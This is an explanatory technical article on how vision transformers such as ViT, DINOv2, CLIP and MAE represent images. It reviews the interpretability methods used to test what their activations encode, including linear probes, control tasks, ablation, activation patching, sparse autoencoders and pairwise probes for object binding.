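# Semantic representations in vision transformers and the intervention methods used to find what they encode

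## How a vision transformer represents an image, and what it means to encode something

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a set of vectors, most of which initially describe one small square of the image. Each layer updates every vector using the others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) took the design almost unchanged from language models, where the vectors represent pieces of text, and showed that with enough training data it could match or beat the convolutional networks that then dominated computer vision. Vision transformers have since become standard image encoders. Engineers train one large network, freeze its weights, and feed its vectors to other programs that classify images, outline objects or estimate depth.

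Nobody specifies in advance what these vectors should hold. Researchers find out afterwards by reading information out of them, swapping them between images, or removing them and seeing what the model then gets wrong. Removal experiments are easy to run but hard to interpret. If a model does worse after losing a component, it may have relied on the information in that component, or the removal may have produced an internal state that never occurs with real images.

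### From pixels to class scores

ViT-B, the "Base" size of vision transformer from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. Given a photograph of two goldfinches on a branch against a pale sky, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the network divides it into a 14 × 14 grid of square patches, each 16 pixels on a side. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a learned linear projection turns them into a vector of 768 numbers, called the patch's token.

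The network adds one more token, called CLS (short for "class"), to the 196 patch tokens. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, so it initially contains no information about goldfinches. The network then adds a learned vector to each token for its position in the sequence, because the later layers would otherwise treat the tokens as an unordered collection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, these position vectors are more similar for nearby patches and for patches in the same row or column. Each patch token therefore contains information about its location before the first layer processes it.

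The tokens then pass through 12 identical blocks with different weights. Each block has two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much of the other's value it receives:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right)V$$

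A ViT-B runs 12 of these operations side by side, called heads, each on vectors of 64 numbers, and a linear layer mixes their joined results. The second step is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which works on each token separately, widening it to 3,072 numbers and narrowing it again. With LN for a normalisation that rescales each token, a block computes

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{out}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

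Both steps add their output to the tokens instead of overwriting them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Setting a token's residual stream to zero after a block is a far more drastic intervention than deleting one attention module's output, because it removes everything the token has accumulated rather than one contribution to the sum.

| Stage | Shape in a ViT-B at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|
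| Image | 224 × 224 × 3 |
| Flattened patches | 196 × 768 |
| Tokens entering the first block | 197 × 768 |
| Queries, keys or values in one head | 197 × 64 |
| Attention weights in one head | 197 × 197 |
| MLP hidden layer | 197 × 3,072 |
| Residual stream after each block | 197 × 768 |
| CLS token at readout | 768 |
| Class scores for ImageNet | 1,000 |

An activation is the value of any of these quantities for a given image. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) lists eight places to measure activations in each block: the two normalisations, the attention output, the MLP's two linear layers and the nonlinearity between them, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. A 12-layer model therefore has 96 candidate locations, and more if heads or tokens are examined separately.

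At the end, a linear layer takes only the CLS token as input and produces one score, or logit, per class. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) point out in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* that this forces attention to carry information from the patches to the CLS token, since the patches are the only input that varies. It also means that after the attention step of the twelfth block, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class scores. An experimenter could replace all 196 of them with noise at that point without changing the prediction, even if those tokens clearly encoded a goldfinch.

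A patch token can also hold information from outside its patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that some heads attend across most of the image even in the lowest layers, so by the middle of the network the token for a square of wing can hold facts about the other bird. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In large models after long training, about 2 percent of patch tokens end up with norms (vector lengths) roughly ten times those of the rest, mostly in plain regions such as the sky behind the birds. They interpret these outliers as a sign that the model reuses uninformative patches to store facts about the whole image. To fix this, they added register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any part of the image. The model can store the same facts in them, and users discard them at the output. Four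 is the usual number, which would bring the ViT-B to 201 tokens.

### The models and what they were trained to do

Most of the experiments on semantic content use a handful of model families that share this architecture and differ in training.

Supervised ViTs learn to predict human labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on larger labelled sets. Touvron and colleagues used the same architecture for DeiT but trained it on ImageNet alone. Its small version, DeiT-S, represents each token with 384 numbers and has six attention heads per layer.

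*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) trained a "student" network without labels to match the output of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. The two networks receive different crops of the same image, and the outputs computed from their CLS tokens must match. Some patches are also hidden from the student but not from the teacher, and the student must match the teacher's output at those positions. The training set was 142 million curated images.

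In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled this recipe up to a model of about 7 billion parameters and distilled smaller models from it. Long training had been making patch tokens less specific to their location, so they added a penalty called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities among an image's patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. DINOv3 has four registers. It uses the patches' relative positions when computing attention, rather than adding position vectors to the tokens.

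CLIP learns from captions by predicting which text in a batch belongs to which image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes training it on 400 million image-text pairs. To classify the goldfinch photograph, a user encodes the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's.

To train a masked autoencoder (MAE), He, Chen and colleagues (*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, 2021) hide 75 percent of an image's patches, run the encoder on the rest, and have a small decoder predict the missing pixels. They discard the decoder after training. They note that pixels, as a prediction target, are at a "lower semantic level" than the categories used in recognition.

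These differences affect what "the model's output" means. A supervised ViT outputs class scores, and CLIP outputs similarities to text. DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE have no output that names a class, so experimenters train a classifier on the frozen tokens and treat its accuracy as the model's performance. If they keep that classifier fixed while disturbing the network, its accuracy can fall either because the information is gone or because it now lies in a direction the classifier never learned to use.

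### What counts as semantic content

Semantic content here means facts about what a picture shows. Four kinds matter most in this literature, and the photograph has all of them. Class is the category an object belongs to, in this case goldfinch. Count is the number of objects, in this case two birds. A relation describes how things are connected, such as the birds being on the branch and one being to the left of the other. Object identity is the fact that a given wing and a given head belong to the same bird. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) frames object identity as whether two patches lie on the same object. Class isn't enough to determine this, because both birds are goldfinches.

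Other properties relate more closely to the image as a pattern of light in space. Position is where a patch lies in the frame, texture is the look of surfaces such as feathers or bark, and depth is distance from the camera. Siméoni and colleagues make a similar distinction between semantic tasks and geometric ones such as depth estimation.

These properties are hard to tell apart in practice because they usually occur together. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a system that registers only how close patches are will appear to track object identity. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that part of the same-object signal fades with distance, while another part follows class. Labels are also ambiguous. Joseph, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, observes that a yellow patch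 on a goldfinch might represent yellow, wing, goldfinch, bird or animal, and that vision has no fixed vocabulary to settle which.

### The instruments

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, separate methods that observe activations from methods that change them.

Probing is an observational method in which a researcher freezes the model, collects activations for many labelled images, and trains a small classifier or regressor, usually linear, to predict a chosen property from them. Decodability is how well the probe predicts that property for images that were not used to train it. Odonnat and colleagues, for example, average the patch tokens at a chosen location into one vector and fit a logistic regression to it.

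In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on a source image, stores one activation, and uses it to replace the activation at the same location while the model processes a target image. If the output for the target image moves toward the output for the source image, the inserted activation had a causal effect in that direction. The term "patching" is unrelated to image patches.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much performance drops. The contribution is commonly replaced with a vector of zeros (zero-ablation), the component's average over many images (mean-substitution), or its activation on another image (resample ablation, or shuffling when the swap happens within a batch). Resample ablation and patching can be the same operation, but they differ in aim. In patching, researchers usually choose the source image for a particular contrast and examine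 how the output shifts, whereas in resample ablation they draw the source at random and measure the loss in performance.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) helps choose what to change. A single number in a token often responds to several unrelated things, and an SAE tries to untangle them by rewriting an activation $x$ as a sum of a few learned features, drawn from a list much longer than the activation itself:

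$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second pushes most entries of $f$ to zero. A researcher can then look at which images activate a feature, or change that feature's value while keeping the others fixed. Cirillo and colleagues caution that an SAE is not guaranteed to contain the concept someone wants to study.

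### Four claims that share one word

Suppose someone says that the attention output in block 8 of the ViT-B "encodes" goldfinch. That sentence can carry at least four different claims.

The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the species from that output. Probing tests this directly, but it doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the information. In a supervised ViT, for example, a probe may read the final patch tokens well even though the class scores ignore them. A good score doesn't necessarily mean the output contains information about species either, because the probe may have learned to recognise yellow, which testing it on a different set of birds would reveal. A poor score is also inconclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

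Saying that a component encodes something can also mean that it matters to the output. For example, removing the attention output of block 8 might stop the model from answering "goldfinch". Ablation can show that a component has this kind of causal effect, but not why. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) describe a rival explanation. Any replacement moves the residual stream by some distance, and some places in a network may be fragile to any move of that size, whatever the component had computed. If ablation leaves the model's output intact, the component may still have contributed, because later layers can compensate for its loss, an effect known from language models as self-repair.

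The third claim, content dependence, is that the image-specific content of the activation matters. To test it, the experimenter replaces the activation with a realistic one unrelated to this photograph, such as the one block 8 produced for a picture of a tractor. If the model still answers "goldfinch", it needed an activation of the right general kind but not the details of this one. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, argue that register tokens behave this way, because class information is decodable from them, yet the models do not appear to require it on the tasks tested. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost evidence for a goldfinch or gained evidence for a tractor. Substituting the average activation avoids adding evidence for another object, but perhaps no single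 image would produce that average. Kousar and Zia add a different control, the size-matched null, which applies a disturbance of the same norm at the same place but scrambles its relation to what the component computed. If the real ablation does more harm than the scrambled one, size and location alone cannot explain the difference.

Most people who say "encodes goldfinch" probably mean the fourth claim, that the species is the part of the content the model uses. The output of block 8 may also reflect colour, pose, place in the frame and the sky behind, and replacing the whole output changes all of these at once. Testing the claim therefore requires a contrast that isolates species. One could patch in the activation from a yellow warbler in the same pose and position, then from another goldfinch in a different pose. If the model uses the species, the first patch should raise the warbler score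 and the second should change little. Predicting a rise in the warbler score is a stricter test than predicting a fall in the goldfinch score. One could also alter a single direction or SAE feature and compare the result with equally large changes in other directions. Success would support the second and third claims as well, for that component and those images. Suitable pairs of photographs are at least imaginable for class, but count is harder to isolate because a third goldfinch on the branch also adds yellow and feather texture and leaves less sky.

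## What can be read from each layer

Decodability is the weakest of the four claims and the only one researchers can test without intervening on the network. Probes take little compute to train, so researchers can train one at every layer and plot how easily a property can be read at each depth. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings for language models, where most of the controls below originated.

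### The linear probe

To probe for species, a researcher runs the frozen network on $N$ labelled photographs and records one activation $h_i$ for each, say the CLS token after block 8. In a ViT-B that is a vector of $d = 768$ numbers. For $C$ species the probe has a $C \times d$ weight matrix $W$ and a bias $b$, and it turns the activation into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_c$$

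Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The score is the share of $M$ new images on which the probe's top class is correct:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_c\, p(c\mid h_j) = y_j\big]$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe works if flat boundaries can separate the species. For a numerical property such as position, researchers use a squared error instead (ridge regression) and report $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe no better than always guessing the average.

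### What a score has to beat

A probe should at least beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. If 80 percent of the photographs in a collection show one bird, a probe for count can be 80 percent accurate by always predicting "one". With 1,000 equally common classes, the baseline falls to 0.1 percent.

An untrained network with the same architecture but random weights sets a higher baseline, because nothing a probe decodes from it was learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) drew artificial scenes with four people and two animals and predicted their 12 position coordinates from the CLS token of DINOv3-B. The trained network reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33. When they tuned the penalty $\lambda$ instead of fixing it, the untrained network rose to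 0.66. Theory predicts something like this, since a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features of an image can approximate almost any smooth property. A probe can therefore decode such properties from a wide enough network before any training. With the 768 numbers in this CLS token, training still made a clear difference, mostly for the small animals.

The third control asks how much the probe could have learned on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model, ELMo, for parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probe on those. Only memorising which word has which tag can solve this control task. They define

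$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. The control also changed which ELMo layer looked best. The first layer had higher accuracy (97.2 percent, against 96.6 for the second), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4, against 26.0 for the first).

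This control doesn't carry over directly to images, because photographs, unlike words, don't recur between training and test sets. If each photograph gets its own random label, any probe will score near chance on new photographs because there is no pattern to generalise. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, obtained 0.02 to 0.20 percent accuracy on a random-label control where chance was 0.1 percent. Such a result is evidence against leakage between the training and test sets, but it is weak evidence about the probe's capacity.

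Positions in the image do recur, though, so they are a better equivalent of the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls on language models: one gives each position a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. With patch tokens, a probe for "this patch shows a bird" might have learned only that birds tend to appear in the middle of photographs. Shuffling the bird labels across photographs, separately for each of the 196 positions, would preserve how often each position is labeled "bird" but remove any other link between a patch and its label.

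*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes such a task a poor stand-in for a real one. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes ran on an untrained model. Control accuracy therefore reflects the representation as well as the probe, and a layer that makes individual words easy to identify will look unselective whatever else it contains. Low selectivity is best interpreted as leaving open what the probe exploited, which is how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it.

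If a small MLP probe beats a linear probe on new images and the result holds up in control experiments, the property is probably present in a nonlinear form. Extra capacity can also reduce accuracy. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), an MLP with 257 times as many parameters as the linear probe predicted depth less accurately on test images, apparently because it overfitted.

### Class becomes easier to read with depth, and pixels harder

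Krishna Kumar trained a probe on the CLS token after every block of three supervised ViTs, using ImageNet classes. At the same points he fitted a linear decoder that tried to reconstruct the original patch vectors, before the position vectors were added, from the current patch tokens. Its score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a decoder that outputs only zeros. These are some of the values for the small model, which has 12 blocks:

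| After block | Class accuracy from CLS token (%) | Recoverability of input patches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 23.4 | 0.152 |
| 7 | 34.0 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 56.8 | 0.055 |
| 12 | 78.8 | 0.034 |

Recoverability and class accuracy don't change at the same rate across the layers. Most of the loss in recoverability happens in the first four blocks, while the last three blocks add about two fifths of the final class accuracy. The two curves also describe different tokens, since the class score comes from the CLS token and the reconstruction from the patch tokens.

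All the information about a bird's species is in the pixels from the start. The blocks move it into the CLS token and rearrange it until a linear boundary can separate goldfinches from warblers. A probe measures how far this process has gone, so its accuracy rises with depth even though later layers add no information about the species.

Comparing networks of different depths needs care for the same reason. After the ninth block, the CLS probe reached 60.4 percent in ViT-B but only 28.9 percent in the 24-block ViT-L. ViT-L needs roughly ten more blocks to catch up, which Krishna Kumar treats as wasted depth. But both networks reach that level about three quarters of the way through, so ViT-L may be spreading the same process over more blocks.

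In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in SigLIP 2, an encoder which, like CLIP, learns from images paired with text. From layer 0 to layer 26, ImageNet probe accuracy rose from 12.8 to 86.3 percent. To measure spatial detail, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from each layer's tokens and scored the result by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error on which higher is better. PSNR fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels, a roughly sevenfold increase in squared error. They conclude that deeper layers discard fine spatial information. They also point to evidence that a decoder trained on more data recovers some of the lost fidelity, so some of the detail is probably still in the tokens but harder to extract.

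Intermediate layers sometimes have more useful features than the last layer, even for semantic tasks. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image-text model for which this is true across a wide range of tasks.

### Which module to probe

All these profiles treat a block as one unit. Odonnat and colleagues measured all eight locations inside each block, in 15 models ranging from 22 million to 7 billion parameters. The models were supervised ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3, and AIMv2, which learns by generating image patches and text in sequence. They tested each on 18 classification datasets, for nearly 90,000 probes in all. The baseline was the usual choice, the residual stream after the final block, and the main quantity was the gain from the best location anywhere in the network:

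$$G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell,\,m}\ \mathrm{acc}(\ell, m) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{last block},\ \text{residual stream})$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $m$ is the module. For each module, the table gives its width in a ViT-L and the share of the 270 model-dataset pairs in which it supplied the best location.

| Module | Width in ViT-L | Best location (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before attention | 1,024 | 6.3 |
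| Attention output | 1,024 | 7.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 1,024 | 3.7 |
| Normalisation before MLP | 1,024 | 9.3 |
| MLP first linear layer | 4,096 | 0.4 |
| MLP nonlinearity | 4,096 | 64.8 |
| MLP second linear layer | 1,024 | 2.2 |
| Residual stream after MLP | 1,024 | 5.9 |

The output of the MLP's nonlinearity is four times as wide as the residual stream, which gives the probe four times as many weights. Width doesn't fully explain the probe's higher accuracy there, because the first linear layer is equally wide and almost never gives the best result. That layer only takes weighted sums of the normalised tokens, and averaging over patches is also a weighted sum, so a linear probe on its output can't compute anything new. The nonlinearity acts on each token before the averaging, so it can create features that a linear probe on the residual stream can't compute. A linear probe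 on these features is in effect an MLP probe with a pretrained hidden layer. Its higher accuracy shows that class is easiest to read there, but the residual stream may still contain the information.

The gains are modest on average. Among the models with 307 million parameters, probing the final block's nonlinearity instead of its residual stream raised mean accuracy from 66.0 to 68.3 percent for the supervised ViT and from 79.8 to 80.2 percent for DINOv3. Using the best location for each dataset added 4.4 points for the supervised ViT and 1.7 for DINOv3. Odonnat and colleagues call these two figures upper bounds because they picked each location by its test accuracy. A 24-block model has 192 locations, and a score near 90 percent on a test set of 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the highest of 192 scores will be partly due to chance.

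The best location also depended on the images. For the 307-million-parameter DINOv2, the largest possible gain was 0.1 points on photographs of flowers and 8.4 on Quickdraw, a collection of doodles. Gains tended to be larger on harder datasets (a rank correlation of 0.87). When the researchers trained probes on clean images and tested them on increasingly corrupted ones, the best depth moved towards earlier layers. A finding such as "class peaks in block 10" therefore applies to a particular network, set of classes and set of images. Odonnat and colleagues probed only averaged patch tokens, so their results don't cover class information in the CLS token or the registers.

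### Reading tokens with the model's own classifier

A supervised ViT already contains a linear readout for class, the final layer that turns the CLS token into scores. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied that layer to every token in every block, with no further training. If $E$ is its weight matrix, with one row per class, and $x_i^b$ is token $i$ after block $b$, the token's class scores are

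$$s_i^b = E\,x_i^b$$

This works because token vectors keep the same number of dimensions throughout the network. The measure of success is $r = 1 - k/|C|$, where $|C|$ is the number of classes and $k is how many of them score higher than the correct one. A token from the goldfinch's wing gets $r = 1$ if goldfinch scores highest and 0.9 if 100 of 1,000 classes score higher.

Vilas and colleagues found that scores rose with depth in all seven models they tested. By the last block of a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first for 60.7 percent of patch tokens. Setting the attention between patch tokens to zero reduced this to 0.12 percent, while cutting attention between the patches and the CLS token left it at 60.7 percent. Patches evidently build up class information by exchanging it with each other, although removing that much attention could also have damaged the tokens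 in other ways.

Another experiment used outlines of the objects to remove their patches from the input. The correct class still ranked first for the remaining background tokens 38.7 percent of the time, down from 56.2 percent. In the goldfinch photograph, that would mean reading "goldfinch" from a branch and the sky.

After the last block, the patch tokens in most of these models can no longer affect the class scores, even though the model's own classifier can decode them. The one variant that classifies by averaging its patch tokens had the lowest decoding rate, 52.1 percent, perhaps because the average can give the correct class even when many individual tokens do not.

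Vilas and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary probes. They trained linear classifiers on ten examples per class for each token position and layer, ranked the tokens by how well the class could be decoded from them, and removed tokens in that order. In some layers the probes decoded class more accurately than the projection did, but their ranking did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's accuracy, whereas a ranking based on $E$ did. The ranking based on $E$ used gradients to estimate how much extra attention to each token would strengthen the correct class in the CLS token, so it used more information than decodability alone.

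The projection requires a model with a class layer and can identify only that layer's classes. An early block may also score low because it encodes the information in directions that only later blocks align with $E$. A trained probe could find this information.

### Splitting attention into position and content

Attention weights show which tokens exchange information, but not whether two tokens match because of what they depict or because of where they are. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two without training a probe. It writes the token at position $p$ for image $x$ as a sum of three parts:

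$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu_1 + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{con}}^{(p)}(x)$$

The term $\mu_1$ is the average over all images and positions. The position part is the average over all images at position $p$, minus $\mu_1$. The content part is the remainder, or how this image's token differs from the average token at that position.

The method then decomposes the matching step of each attention head. Before scaling and softmax, the score between a query token $a$ and a key token $b$ is $a^{\top}W_Q W_K^{\top} b$. A singular value decomposition of $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ turns this into a sum of separate channels, or modes:

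$$a^{\top}W_QW_K^{\top}b = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(a^{\top}u_i)(v_i^{\top}b)$$

Mode $i$ contributes strongly when the query points along $u_i$ and the key points along $v_i$. Substituting the three parts for $a$ and $b$ shows how much of each mode's contribution comes from content-content, content-position, or position-position interactions.

On 5,000 ImageNet images, interactions involving content made up most of the total in both a supervised ViT-B and DINOv2-B. Interactions between content and position had a larger share in DINOv2. The position parts of the 256 patches formed a recognisable two-dimensional sheet at every depth in DINOv2, but had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5 in the supervised model. A probe could read position almost perfectly from early layers of both models and with about 20 percent accuracy from the deepest. Position stayed readable to a greater depth in DINOv2 than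 in the supervised model.

"Content" here covers everything that varies between images at a fixed position, including lighting and feather texture as well as species. The paper describes these interactions as semantic, but the decomposition alone doesn't show that they are. The paper also found that linear probes could not decode position from the content part. This check is weaker than it looks, because subtracting the average at each position removes the differences that a linear probe relies on. Position could remain in some other form, for example if tokens vary more in the centre of the frame than at its edges. The method also analyses only how queries match keys, and leaves out the values, which carry the information that attention moves.

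### From decodable to represented

A probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property being tested. In the experiment by Vilas and colleagues, for example, backgrounds helped identify the class. The usual remedy is to test on images where the two no longer occur together. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two visual styles, trained position probes on one and tested them on the other. With averaged patch tokens from DINOv3-B, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles. For the untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained network's position directions therefore transfer in part, and better than the untrained network's, but a substantial part of the original score depended on the style.

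Information may also be present in an activation but unused by the rest of the model. The last block's patch tokens are the clearest case, because the architecture guarantees that they go unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same for object counts.

It is also possible that the probe assembled the property itself from ingredients that the network never combined. To gauge this, Kutluozen and colleagues reversed the probe and predicted the activation $f$ from the known properties $z$ of the scene:

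$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - W_{\text{rev}}z - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

The reverse measure is the share of the activation's variance that the properties account for. It was 0.18 for the trained DINOv3-B and 0.02 for the untrained one, a far wider gap than the ordinary probes had shown. Twelve coordinates can explain at most twelve directions' worth of variance, and in one of the two styles the trained network reached 35 percent of that maximum, compared with 5 percent for the untrained one. Training increased the share of variance that position explained, but most of the variance was still related to other things. From the small to the large DINOv3 model, ordinary $R^2$ rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse measure fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

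A property that accounts for a small share of the variance can still matter to the model, since later layers can amplify a faint direction. The reverse measure therefore helps to judge whether a property is prominent in the representation, but not whether the network uses it.

### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe fails when, with the data and regularization penalty used, it finds no weighted sum of the activation's numbers that predicts the property on new images. The property may be absent from the activation, but the probe may also have had too little data or too strong a penalty, or the property may be encoded nonlinearly. For example, suppose an activation contains two numbers, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the property is whether they have the same sign. The activation determines the answer, but no flat boundary can classify more than three of the four combinations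 correctly. Whether two patches belong to the same object may have this form, because it depends on how two tokens relate.

A linear probe can also fail when features are linearly encoded. A network can pack more features into an activation than the activation has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that the resulting interference can defeat a linear probe. The result also depends on the penalty, as the untrained network's jump from 0.33 to 0.66 shows, and on which tokens are probed. After one block of ViT-S, a probe can read only 3 percent of classes from the CLS token because nearly all the information is still in the patches.

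If a linear probe fails at one layer but works at a later one, the information must have been present at the earlier layer, somewhere among the tokens and in some form, because each layer computes its output only from the one before. Failure on the final CLS token of a supervised ViT, despite ample data and a well-chosen penalty, supports a stronger conclusion. The class scores are a linear function of that token, so although the property may still be there in a nonlinear form, the model's last step cannot read it out.

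## Decoding which patches belong to the same object

In the photograph of two goldfinches, a probe for species can work on one patch at a time, but a probe for whether a particular wing and head belong to the same bird needs both patches as input. Cognitive scientists call the grouping of features into objects "binding". A system needs some form of binding to count the birds or outline each one separately.

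In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi, Ungar and Kording trained probes to decode from pairs of patch tokens whether both patches belong to the same object, a relation they named IsSameObject. This relation doesn't depend on how the objects are numbered. A probe trained to label single patches "bird 1" or "bird 2" would have no consistent meaning to learn, because the numbering is arbitrary in each photograph.

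### Probes that take two patches

Let $x$ and $y$ be two patch tokens from the same layer, each with $d$ numbers, and let $\sigma$ be the function that turns a score into a probability. Li and colleagues compared three main forms:

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \sigma(w^{\top}x + w^{\top}y + b)$$

$$p_{\text{diag}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i y_i + b\Big)$$

$$p_{\text{quad}} = \sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b), \qquad W_1, W_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{k\times d},\ k \ll d$$

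The linear probe gives each patch a number and adds the two numbers, which can't solve the problem in general. Suppose two patches of the first goldfinch get the numbers $p$ and $q$, and two patches of the second get $r$ and $s$. The same-bird pairs score $p+q$ and $r+s$, and two of the different-bird pairs score $p+r$ and $q+s$. Both sets have the same total, so the same-bird pairs can't both score above a threshold while these different-bird pairs both score below it. A linear probe can still beat guessing by learning that some patches, such as those on a large wall, belong to the same object as many others.

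The diagonal probe multiplies the two tokens number by number, so it can register agreement between them. It has as many weights as the linear probe, but it assumes that the signal lies in individual coordinates. The low-rank quadratic probe drops this assumption. It projects both tokens into a space of $k$ dimensions and compares them there. To make the answer the same for $(x,y)$ and $(y,x)$, Li and colleagues set $W_2 = SW_1$, where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of plus and minus ones. With $u_i$ for the $i$-th row of $W_1$, the score is then

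$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(u_i^{\top}x)(u_i^{\top}y) + b$$

If two patches have similar values along $u_i$, they are more likely to count as one object when $s_i = 1$ and less likely when $s_i = -1$.

An attention head matches queries to keys in nearly the same way, but its two projections don't have to be related by a sign matrix, and it applies a softmax to the resulting scores. Information that a quadratic probe can decode is therefore at least in a form that the next layer's attention could use.

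### Accuracy across models

The images came from ADE20K, a set of scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects. Most pairs of patches in these scenes lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. Li and colleagues trained a quadratic probe at every layer of seven models and reported the best layer of each, with depth running from 0 to 1:

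| Model | Depth of best layer | Best accuracy (%) | Points above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 88.8 | 16.2 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 87.5 | 14.9 |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7 | 14.1 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3 | 3.7 |

In DINOv2-Large, the probe makes almost two thirds fewer errors than a baseline that always gives the same answer. From the middle layers on, it does better than the linear and diagonal probes, which suggests that the signal is pairwise and spread over many coordinates.

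Always giving the same answer is a weak baseline, though. Li and colleagues also tried a rule that learns only a distance threshold and labels two patches as the same object if their embeddings are closer than that. It reached 77.2 percent, slightly more than the best MAE probe. The comparison between models also isn't entirely even. To give CLIP the same patch grid as DINOv2, they cut each enlarged image into crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so CLIP processed each scene in pieces, while DINOv2 processed it whole.

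MAE has the same architecture as the other models, so Li and colleagues take its low score as evidence that binding comes from certain training objectives and not from the architecture. They suggest that DINO's objective rewards features that stay constant across crops of the same object, and that class labels and captions provide useful hints about objects. These explanations deserve little weight, because Li and colleagues explained a different pattern just as readily in an earlier version of the paper. That version attached the last three accuracies to the wrong models, with MAE at 82.9 percent and the supervised model at 76.3, and they argued that reconstructing hidden patches promotes grouping while image-level labels do not.

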